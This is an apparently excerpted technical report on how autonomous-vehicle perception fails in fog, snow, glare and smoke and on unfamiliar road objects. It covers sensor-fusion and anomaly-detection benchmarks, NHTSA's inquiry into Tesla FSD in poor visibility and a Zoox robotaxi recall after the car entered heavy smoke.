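The separate branches affected the two sensors very differently. For radar alone, they raised accuracy from 41 to 89 in fog and from 43 to 65 in heavy snow (30% overlap in three dimensions), so much of the information was evidently already in the radar data. But the score in normal weather also rose, from 38 to 64, so the larger network and improved training must account for some of the gain. For lidar alone, the branches added 19 points in rain but only 3 in sleet and 4 in heavy snow. This pattern fits a real loss of lidar signal in sleet and snow, although the gains were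 larger under a stricter overlap rule.

AW-MoE also introduces a new shared cause of failure. It uses camera images to select the branch that processes both the lidar and the radar data, so a wrong selection affects both. When Lin and colleagues used the lidar and radar data to select the branch instead, the system recognised only 52% of the foggy frames correctly, and detection accuracy in fog fell from 95 to 11. Selection from camera images was almost always correct on K-Radar, but a covered lens or unfamiliar weather could cause a wrong selection.

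### Simulated weather and undegraded radar

Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about radar in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, a study of cooperative perception, in which nearby cars share sensor data by radio. Their simulator applied weather effects to the camera images, and they added a physical model of rain and fog for the lidar. They left the radar undegraded because earlier studies had reported negligible effects on radar and no validated model of radar degradation was available.

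The average precision of a system using lidar and cameras fell from 67 in clear weather to 33 in fog with light traffic. A system using radar and cameras scored 65 in both conditions. A system using lidar and radar fell from 75 to 65, so the degraded lidar data reduced the combined result even though the radar was unaffected.

The radar system's performance is stable partly because of the simulation's assumption that weather does not affect radar. The attenuation figures support that assumption for fog, but it is less accurate for the heaviest simulated rain, 40 mm per hour. The farthest distance in the simulation is 140 metres. With the constants from Weihmayr and colleagues, a radar that can just detect an object at that distance in clear air would detect it only within about 114 metres in the heaviest rain. The simulation omits wet or muddy radar covers, which would reduce the range further,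 and it also omits snow.

Detection can be poor even when weather does not degrade the radar. The synthetic data set *FogDrive* (2026) also leaves radar unaffected by fog. Adding radar to a camera and lidar detector helped at every fog density, but it helped least in dense fog, where the other sensors were weakest. The simulated radar faced forwards, covered only 43% of the labelled objects and did not record how strongly objects reflected its waves, so a better radar might have helped more.

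Yazgan and colleagues also tested their method on real recordings from a truck. Adding radar to a lidar detector in the simplest way lowered its score in fog from 25.8 to 24.5. The score rose to 33.8 when they combined several radar frames and added software that used the radar's speed measurements to direct the network's attention to moving objects. The foggy recordings came only from motorways, where detection was easier, so they can't be used to measure how much fog harms each sensor.

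The two views of radar therefore apply to different conditions. Treating radar as stable is reasonable in fog, and in moderate rain at city distances, as long as its cover stays clean, but not in torrential rain or when slush or wet mud covers the sensor. In snow, radar may still work but be too imprecise to replace lidar, which would explain why combined detectors do badly even if the radar signal hardly weakens.

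### What average accuracy hides

Separate average miss rates for two sensors do not show how often both miss the same object. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 40% of cars in heavy snow, the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 40%.

Averages over a whole data set can hide poor results in severe weather. L4DR scores 77.5 on K-Radar as a whole, close to its 76.8 in normal weather, but only 53.8 in heavy snow. Brief failures barely change these averages. If spray from a lorry blinds the camera and the lidar for two seconds in an hour's drive, it affects 0.06% of the frames, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in that time.

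The scoring can also leave out the most important cases. The K-Radar results above cover only cars, not pedestrians or cyclists. In the truck recordings, Yazgan and colleagues counted only cars that had returned at least one lidar or radar point, so a car that fog or spray had hidden completely from both sensors did not count as a miss.

Cao and colleagues' count of joint misses did not include radar or separate results by weather. Researchers could make a first estimate for cars by running separate camera, lidar and radar detectors on K-Radar and counting joint misses in each kind of weather. The estimate for a fully blocked camera would still depend on nine drives.

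## Tests with objects absent from the training data

Bad weather weakens the signals that reach a car's sensors, but the car can miss an unfamiliar object even on a clear day. Such objects are a common hazard. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, cite an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

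### A fixed list of answers

Most perception networks learn a closed list of classes, such as road, car, person and building. A segmentation network assigns every camera pixel or laser point to one of them. It calculates a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network cannot output "none of these". Suppose a network with 19 classes gives some laser points a score of 5 for "road" and 0 for each of the other 18. The formula converts these scores to an 89% probability of road. If all 19 scores were five points lower, the result would still be 89%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A network can therefore assign a high probability to a label even when the evidence for every class is weak.

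*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar network that labelled an armchair on the road as "road". This is a miss, because the car treats the space the armchair occupies as free. In an example from Nekrasov and colleagues, another network labelled a chair as "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The car still treats that chair as an obstacle, although its software may predict that the chair will drive away.

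Detectors that draw boxes around objects have a similar weakness. They report only objects from a fixed list of classes and treat everything else as background. If nobody boxed an object in a training recording, the detector learns to ignore it.

### One mattress, two networks

Suppose a mattress 20 centimetres thick lies flat on the road, 40 metres ahead of a self-driving car. The car's camera records a pale rectangle. Its network was trained on many pale rectangles on roads, nearly all of them painted markings or repaired asphalt, so it labels the mattress "road".

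The roof-mounted lidar is 1.8 metres above the ground and has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees, about 0.35 degrees apart. The mattress fills about 0.4 degrees of its vertical view, so usually only one row of points lands on it. These points lie slightly above the road, as they would on a speed bump, and the lidar network also classifies them as road.

The two networks used different cues, but neither had a suitable class to choose. The way developers prepare training data makes this likely. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process for lidar, where annotators correct a network's draft labels while consulting camera images from the same drive. The researchers then convert the labels of three data sets to one list of 19 classes. Objects outside the list, such as benches, go into a category that training and scoring both ignore.

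If a developer uses the same drives and list to train its camera network, both networks have the same gaps, as with the overturned lorry. Even recording a mattress may not help, because neither network learns anything from it if an annotator marks it as "other object".

### Ways to catch an object without a class

One remedy is to detect obstacles by their geometry. Software divides the space around the car into small cells. A laser pulse that returns from 40 metres away has crossed every cell on the way, so the software marks those cells as free and the last one as occupied. Cells that no pulse has reached remain unknown. The software then removes the road surface and treats anything solid left in the lane as an obstacle, whatever it is. Neural networks can also learn to predict this *occupancy* from camera images.

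The difficult step is separating a low object from the road. If the car misjudges its own tilt by 0.3 degrees, the road 40 metres ahead appears 21 centimetres too high or too low, more than the thickness of the mattress. With a height threshold of 30 centimetres, the car would miss the mattress, but with one of 10 centimetres it would treat some stretches of empty road as obstacles. Nekrasov and colleagues report that ground-removal programs are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects. An occupancy detector also does not distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block. None of the tests below evaluates a plain occupancy detector, so they do not show how many misses one would prevent.

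Another remedy is to score how unusual each pixel or point is and flag those above a threshold. The simplest score is 1 minus the highest class probability, which is 11% for the points in the example above. Using the highest raw class score instead keeps information that the probabilities discard, such as whether that score is 5 or 0.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, measure distance from the known classes. Their method, LIDO, works in four steps:

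1. The network describes each laser point with a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow with a direction and a length.
2. During training, the software averages the arrows of each known class to form a prototype.
3. On the road, a point scores highly if its arrow is far from every prototype in direction and the network is also unsure of its class.
4. The software averages this with a second score, which is high for short arrows, because training lengthened the arrows of known classes.

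Training can also include artificial anomalies. Li, Xiang and colleagues take a patch of road from a lidar recording, raise part of it into a random, smooth bump and label the bump as an anomaly. They also correct for networks' tendency to be less confident about rare classes, such as bicycles, than about roads and buildings.

Another remedy is to use vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures and can recognize many more kinds of object than a driving data set contains. Such a model converts an image region and a phrase into lists of numbers that are close together when the two match. Software can then check whether a pale rectangle is closer to "mattress" than to "road". *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that using this kind of model raised a camera method's average precision on one benchmark from 46.0 to 69.5.

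Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, criticize these models for not representing where an object belongs. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane, though its name is the same in both places. Vision-language models also depend on the camera image, so glare or fog can make them fail.

### Camera benchmarks

The first tests used camera images. For Lost and Found (2016), researchers placed small obstacles on streets and recorded them with a stereo camera. Fishyscapes (2019) reuses some of those images and adds ordinary street scenes with objects pasted into them. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one track with web images of unusual objects and another with images of obstacles placed on roads. Chan, Lis and colleagues, who created it, blamed slow progress largely on the lack of solid benchmarks.

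Progress since then has been fast. The table, based on results that Mu and colleagues collected, compares an early method with the best listed result, which may come from a different method in each column. "False alarms" means the share of normal pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels.

| Benchmark | Images | Average precision, early | Best | False alarms, early | Best |
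|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 | 49 (2022) | 97 | 41% | 2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 382 | 5 (2022) | 95 | 13% | 0.05% |
| Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | 100 | 37 (2021) | 94 | 15% | 0.5% |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 30 | 49 (2021) | 98 | 17% | 0.04% |

The test sets are small, so these scores may make the problem look closer to solved than it is. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) also points out that such benchmarks usually score only the road region, so false alarms on buildings or vegetation do not count.

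Mu and colleagues add that many methods react to unusual texture and may overlook an ordinary object in the wrong place. So they trained LARAD on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved familiar roadside objects into the lane. LARAD achieved the highest average precision on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, but its false-alarm rate on the Lost and Found images was 11.6%, compared with 0.5% for the best method. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the many tiny, isolated obstacles in those images, which the layout of the scene does little to help detect.

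CODA (2022) collects unusual objects from existing driving recordings, some of which include lidar. Its labels are bounding boxes rather than pixel masks, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. Nekrasov and colleagues note that some of CODA's objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in training data. A good result may therefore come partly from familiar objects.

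### Lidar tests on real road debris

Nekrasov and colleagues made the first public data set of real road anomalies with detailed lidar labels. Their car carried a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. They recorded 70 drives with anomalies and staged 68 of them by placing objects that did not appear in the training data, such as chairs, buckets and a surfboard, on quiet roads.

A scan contains about 100,000 laser points, and typically only a few dozen of them belong to an anomaly. The test covers only objects within 50 metres that returned at least five points, so it excludes the hardest cases. The mattress at 40 metres would count only if its single row contained at least five points.

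The table shows results for lidar alone on the 51 test drives. An object counts as "outlined" if the predicted and true sets of points overlap by at least half of their combined size. The last column is calculated from the published recognition scores and includes detections that are in the right place but poorly outlined.

| Method | Average precision | Normal points flagged at 95% detection | Objects outlined | False objects per correct one |
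|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score (2025) | 1 | 81% | 26% | 89 |
| Ensemble of three networks (2025) | 5 | 58% | 17% | 12 |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) | 61 | 3% | 26% | 1.5 |

The ensemble treats disagreement among its three separately trained networks as a sign of an anomaly. It raised fewer false alarms than the other methods from 2025, but when set to catch 95% of the anomalous points, it also flagged more than half of the normal ones. Nekrasov and colleagues observed that individual networks often gave anomalies familiar labels with high confidence. The ensemble cannot detect this error if all three networks make the same one.

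The method from 2026 improved average precision more than tenfold by producing far fewer false objects. It outlined no more real objects than the simplest method did. A car might still brake for an object the software outlined badly, so a rate of 26% does not mean the car would hit the other 74% of objects.

Mosco and colleagues criticise the data set for its simple scenes and small number of anomalies. They built larger test sets by inserting computer models of objects into real lidar scans and calculating where the beams would hit. These sets are more varied, but Yan and colleagues reply that inserted objects do not fully reproduce real reflections and noise.

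### What a 95% detection rate costs

A method can catch every anomaly by flagging everything, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because normal points far outnumber anomalous ones. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that the 19 validation drives of the lidar data set contain 1,960 scans and 193.9 million points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. An average scan therefore has about 99,000 points, including about 45 anomalous ones.

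ReinSeg adds camera images to LIDO. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous points, it also wrongly flags 10.6% of the normal ones, or 20.55 million points. Each scan has on average about 10,500 false points and 42 correct ones, so one flagged point in 248 belongs to an anomaly. About 97% of the false points lie on the road surface, where they are most likely to make the car brake.

| Method | Sensors | Average precision | Normal points flagged | False points per scan |
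|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | Lidar | 7 | 37% | 36,900 |
| LIDO | Lidar | 28 | 35% | 34,500 |
| ReinSeg without images | Lidar | 30 | 12.9% | 12,700 |
| ReinSeg | Lidar, eight cameras | 36 | 10.6% | 10,500 |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues | Lidar | 74 | 1.4% | 1,400 |

The last column assumes that every method processed the same points. Software can discard isolated false points by requiring several points close together or by waiting for the next scan, but this also removes small, distant objects that return only a few points.

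Unfamiliar objects are also much rarer on ordinary roads than in these tests. Suppose one lies in the car's lane every 1,000 kilometres. At 50 km/h and ten scans a second, the lidar makes 720,000 scans over that distance. If the software falsely detects an object in one scan in 10,000, the car gets 72 false alarms for each real object. Developers can raise the detection threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the car misses more real objects.

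### Camera and lidar on the same unfamiliar objects

Two studies from 2026 test whether a camera helps a lidar network with unfamiliar objects. For DriveOSS, Yan and colleagues recorded 52 drives in clear and cloudy weather, at night, and in rain and snow. Of these, 33 contain objects such as ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts, which the researchers kept out of the training data. They tested the networks LCPS and Mask4Former with and without a camera, and LIDO with lidar alone. The LCPS and Mask4Former results below use the entropy of the class probabilities as the anomaly score.

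| Network | Sensors | Average precision | Normal points flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCPS | Lidar | 1.4 | 47% |
| LCPS | Lidar and camera | 1.6 | 54% |
| Mask4Former | Lidar | 11.0 | 99% |
| Mask4Former | Lidar and camera | 7.1 | 97% |
| LIDO | Lidar | 4.4 | 33% |

The camera did not consistently help either network, although it clearly helped with known classes. In drives without unfamiliar objects, it raised Mask4Former's score on those classes from 35 to 48. In the test drives, which took place elsewhere, it lowered the score from 31 to 28. This fits the idea that a second sensor adds little when its network has learned from the same list. But the fusion networks used only one forward-facing image, so they had no image of objects beside or behind the car, where the lidar still provided data.

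ReinSeg avoids that limitation by using eight cameras around the car. The images can change the lidar network's description of each point by at most 10% of the description's length. Adding the images raised average precision from 30.0 to 35.7 and improved results on 16 of the 19 drives. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 10% cap, the share of normal points flagged rose to 78% and average precision fell to 18.4, well below the score without images.

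Zhang and colleagues' control experiments suggest that visual evidence from the scene accounts for less of the gain than they claim. Training the extra layers without any images produced about half of the total gain, raising average precision to 33.0. Replacing the images with fixed values learned in training gave an average precision of 33.5 and a false-alarm rate of 10.7%, compared with 10.6% for real images. When the finished system received images from a different place on the same drive, its average precision was still 35.0.

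The lidar method of Li, Xiang and colleagues scored 74 on the same drives, twice the score of ReinSeg, which uses eight cameras. Better training for one sensor achieved more here than adding another, but the two systems differ in many other ways, so cameras may still help. A fairer test would add cameras to the stronger lidar method.

The two studies show how much fusion helps, but neither includes a count of the unfamiliar objects that separate camera and lidar detectors both missed. They therefore do not give the correlation ρ for such objects. Both data sets already contain the synchronised images and labels needed for that count.

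### How many kinds of object remain unseen

Benchmarks contain only objects that researchers thought of or happened to find. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that the rest may be too numerous to find by driving. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compares two hypothetical worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each much rarer.

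If there are N equally common kinds and a car meets each of them once every M miles on average, the expected number still unseen after m miles is

N × e^(−m/M)

The table applies this to a billion miles (1.6 billion kilometres) of testing. It assumes that developers fix every kind they encounter and that every fix works.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
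| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds still unseen | 0.005 | 99,000 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The two worlds look equally dangerous at the start, and testing produces the same number of surprises in both, but it removes almost all the danger in the first and 1% in the second. Statisticians call the pattern in the second world a heavy or long tail, because many rare events together account for much of the risk.

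In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that a surprise may be a new combination of familiar things. The training data may contain signs, poles and people, but a stop sign in a road worker's hand requires different behaviour from one on a fixed post. He also warns that retraining may not fix a known problem, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. Companies therefore use remote staff to help when the car cannot handle a situation. This works only if the car recognises that it needs help, and networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar situations.

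Developers can argue that large fleets, simulation and generative world models reduce the number of rare objects missing from the training data. A larger fleet finds rare objects sooner because it covers more miles. But in the hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of rare object, 37% would remain unseen after 100 billion miles of driving, and a car in the fleet would still encounter a new kind every 2.7 million miles. These encounters also have to be detected, which is difficult if the networks confidently label the objects as road.

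Once developers know about fallen mattresses, they can use a simulator to place one on thousands of streets instead of waiting for more real cases. A generative world model, a network that learns from recordings and produces new driving scenes, can also vary the light, weather and traffic. This should help most with new combinations of familiar things. Koopman expects generated data to help with some of these combinations, but thinks it probably won't be enough, because it reflects the statistics of the data the model learned from.

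The lidar experiments offer some evidence for the developers' side. Li, Xiang and colleagues first trained their system on real objects that the label list excluded, such as bins and parking meters, and its average precision on the validation drives was 2. When they trained it on artificial bumps instead, it reached 67, although the bumps did not represent any particular object. Artificial data can therefore teach a network to detect kinds of object absent from its training data. The test objects mostly stood on the road, as the bumps did, so the result may not extend to a ladder sticking out from the back of a lorry.

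Koopman's calculation treats every kind of object as a separate problem, so its result depends on how many similar kinds each fix also covers. If fixing one kind also fixed 99 others, the 100,000 kinds would form 1,000 groups, and a billion miles of testing would reveal 63% of the groups. If each fix covered 1,000 kinds, there would be only 100 groups, and the second world would be equivalent to the first.

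Developers could estimate how many kinds of surprise exist by counting repeats. If testing produces 1,000 surprises, almost every late one will be a repeat if there are 100 kinds, while about 990 will occur only once if there are 100,000. Two surprises should count as the same kind only if the fix for one also works for the other. Developers can check this by fixing the first and then replaying the recording of the second.

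## Investigations of driving in glare, fog, dust and smoke

Tests on recordings measure how well a detector works, but not what a whole car does when its perception fails on a public road. Two official US files offer some evidence on this. One concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone, and the other a driverless taxi that entered a smoke-covered fire scene. Such files can show how a particular failure happened but are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because investigators start from the incidents and know little about uneventful driving in the same conditions.

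### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system cannot handle the situation. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how FSD performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. Four crashes prompted the inquiry, three of them involving Model 3 cars. In the other, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

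The count has since risen to nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA summarized the first stage of the inquiry in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Its main finding was that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

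Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also developed software to detect when camera visibility is degraded, and installed it in new and existing cars through an update.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A car using FSD has the fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to its degradation detection |
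| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the inquiry, covering 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the inquiry, now covering 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests for information |

NHTSA upgraded the investigation from a "preliminary evaluation" to an "engineering analysis". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The upgrade does not mean NHTSA has found a defect. The second stage covers more vehicles because it adds the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the larger number is not a sign of a growing problem.

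Tesla's analysis indicated that the update to degradation detection "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. That could mean anything from a slightly earlier warning to an avoided collision, and Tesla did not make the same claim for the other six. Three out of nine is also not a reliable estimate of how often the update would help, because NHTSA did not pick these crashes at random, and even a random sample of nine would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 7% to 70%. When it opened the second stage, NHTSA wrote that the data raised concerns about the detection software both as Tesla first deployed it and as later updated. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

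In April 2025 Tesla announced a method it called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates degradation from glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results. If the method uses a camera's raw readings, as its name suggests, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not from pixels that glare had already driven to their maximum value. It would probably also help less in fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

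### A detector that may depend on the same cameras

The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, not a failure to detect vehicles. The warning is a form of redundancy, because a collision without warning happens only if FSD misses a car in the glare and the degradation detector also misses the glare. If the detector recognises the glare, the driver may still have time to brake.

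FSD relies only on cameras, so its degradation detector probably judges visibility from the same images it uses for driving. This is an inference, because no public document describes the software in detail, but the names of two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", are consistent with it. If the inference is right, a single cause can make both the perception network and the detector fail. Low sun, for example, can hide a vehicle from the network and also degrade the images the detector needs to recognise the problem. Extra cameras help only a little, because the forward-facing ones all face the same sun and the side and rear ones do not show the road ahead. Fog and dust surround the car and affect every camera.

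Systems that share an input don't always fail together, though. If glare turns an image completely white, software can't find a car in it but can easily detect that the image is white. Lin and colleagues' software, described earlier, correctly identified the weather from camera images in 99% of cases. Thin haze may be more dangerous for the warning system, because it can hide a distant car while nearby lane markings still look sharp. The following figures are hypothetical.

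| | Strong glare | Thin haze | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving in poor visibility | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Perception misses a vehicle | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Detector gives no warning | 1% | 60% | 48% |
| Both fail | 0.5% | 3% | 2.5% |

If perception misses and warning failures were independent, they would occur together in 6.7% of cases. The actual figure is lower because the warning system works best where perception is worst. Of the misses that occur without a warning, 96% happen in haze, which looks like the milder condition, so a developer who tested only in strong glare would consider the warning system almost perfect.

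Gaps in the training data, such as a lack of dust storms, could make the two fail together more often. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the detector's training and test data contain, and how often the detector was right or wrong. The answers would help distinguish failures caused by a lack of training from those caused by a loss of signal, as the experiments with snow did.

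The driver is the last safeguard, but sun and fog can impair the driver's vision as well as the car's sensors. A driver can lower the visor or slow down, but may see no reason to while the car seems to be driving normally. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

### How early a warning has to come

At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 metres before braking and about 48 more while stopping on a dry road. A warning therefore has to come at least 90 metres before a stationary obstacle, or just over three seconds at that speed. A driver who has been supervising instead of steering may take longer to react.

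In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, neither the cameras nor the driver can make out an obstacle 90 metres away. The detector has to respond to the fog itself rather than to signs that perception has missed something, because a warning immediately before the crash is almost no help. The car has to slow to about 67 km/h to be able to stop within the visible distance.

In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asks Tesla to break this delay into parts:

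- the time from when fog or another obscurant comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from recognition until the system decides to keep driving or hand over
- the time from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- the time from the alert until the system disengages

NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or slows down by itself before it disengages, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. The last question is hard for a developer to answer fully, because the logs have no entry for a condition that the software never flags.

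The letter covers only conditions that the car cannot compensate for. NHTSA is not asking for warnings in ordinary rain or darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with, or in light that the camera can handle by changing its exposure.

A more sensitive detector would also raise more false alarms, as with the monitors and anomaly detectors described earlier. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to report any effect on the rate of misses. It has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes real warnings easier to overlook. It is not publicly known whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers.

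### "Radar Saves Us"

In one of the 24 requests, NHTSA asks for the internal messages, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had submitted earlier in the inquiry. NHTSA considers the document relevant to design changes in the degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone.

Electrek suggests that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects situations cameras miss. The title makes that plausible, but the contents are not public. Electrek also quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accepted that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but argued that ordinary radar made the combined signal worse. A later section discusses this dispute.

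Fog barely weakens radar signals, so radar might have detected a vehicle that the cameras missed. Comparing radar and camera data could also have exposed the cameras' failure. The benefit would have varied from crash to crash, because radar detects moving vehicles more reliably than stationary ones or pedestrians. FSD lost track of or never detected the vehicle ahead in several crashes, but NHTSA's summary does not specify whether those vehicles were moving. The public record therefore does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the crashes, including the fatal one.

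The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement implies more capability than the system has. Such claims also affect redundancy, because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over in fog.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. On 5 August it asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and the measures against false alarms. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or announced a recall.

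### Counting crashes from incomplete records

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is one for every 356,000, but this ratio does not measure the risk of using FSD in fog. The 3.2 million vehicles are all those in which anyone has ever activated FSD, even once. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for FSD's total monthly mileage since July 2024, but not for a breakdown by visibility. To judge whether FSD does worse than people, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of human drivers in equally poor visibility.

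The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. As with test sets, missing labels can hide relevant cases, since a search for fog will miss a crash that nobody labelled as foggy. The count also excludes cases in which the driver braked in time. NHTSA selected the nine crashes because visibility was poor, so they do not show what proportion of FSD crashes poor visibility causes.

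Outsiders can check very little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents NHTSA had posted were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's responses has no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked NHTSA to withhold the marked information in the company's data on eight incidents.

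To establish that glare was a shared cause, making both perception and the degradation detector fail, an analyst would need the camera images, the detector's output and the software version for each crash. But in Tesla's crash reports, the software version and the description of events are usually blacked out as confidential, as Electrek found when it examined a crash in Texas in May 2026. The public version of that report does not show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system.

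More crashes therefore do not necessarily provide more evidence about visibility. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further deaths-involving crashes from federal records, again without a clear indication of which system was in use. A month earlier, a Tesla had driven through a closed stretch of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or found that poor visibility played a part, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If his account is true, there was no alert driver to act as the last backup, regardless of what the cameras recorded.

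### A Zoox robotaxi in heavy smoke

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, operates robotaxis that have no driver to warn. On 20 June 2026, an empty one came upon a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where firefighters or police had not yet put out cones. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out in reverse. The emergency crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

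Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its robotaxis on public roads because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox filed the first version of its recall report on 8 July, before the new software was ready, and released the software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident, without having to bring the cars in. In the meantime, it strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires, which in effect tightened their operating limits.

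Zoox has said its robotaxi combines cameras, lidar and radar, so unlike Tesla's cars, it did not depend on one kind of sensor. But Zoox named no sensors in the recall report and left the field for the cause of the defect blank. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), lists the affected component as self-driving software. Neither document supports a claim that the smoke blinded every sensor.

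Several explanations fit the published facts. The smoke may have hidden the scene from the cameras and lidar while the radar still received echoes from the fire engines. This is physically likely because smoke particles, like fog droplets, are much smaller than a radar wavelength. The echoes could have shown that large objects stood ahead, but not that the road was closed or that a hose lay across it.

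Alternatively, the sensors may have recorded the smoke clearly and the software may have misjudged it. Laser pulses reflect off dense smoke, as they do off fog, and developers often filter out the resulting points so that the car doesn't brake for exhaust fumes or steam. The same filter can also remove points produced by smoke from a fire. In that case, more sensors would have helped only if their software treated smoke differently.

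The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected either an obstacle or a problem with its own view. Zoox said its quick software fix improved an "existing capability" to detect heavy smoke. The fix changed no hardware, so the sensors must already have supplied some usable information about smoke. Recognising smoke is easier than detecting a firefighter through it, and may be enough for the car to avoid the scene.

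Zoox reviewed its data for similar events and found no others. The software had been on the road for 58 days when the incident happened. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, because it is compatible with an expected number of events anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 over the same driving. Zoox has also not published how many smoke-covered scenes its cars encountered, and one failure in 500 encounters would be a much smaller problem than one in 2, which would be alarming.

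The recall illustrates how a shared cause can affect a whole fleet. Every car had the same software, so Zoox reported that 100% of them had the defect, although only one had entered a fire scene. Smoke from a large fire could spread across several streets and disrupt several robotaxis at once, which would block more of the roads that fire engines need. The shared software also let Zoox send the remedy to every car on one day.

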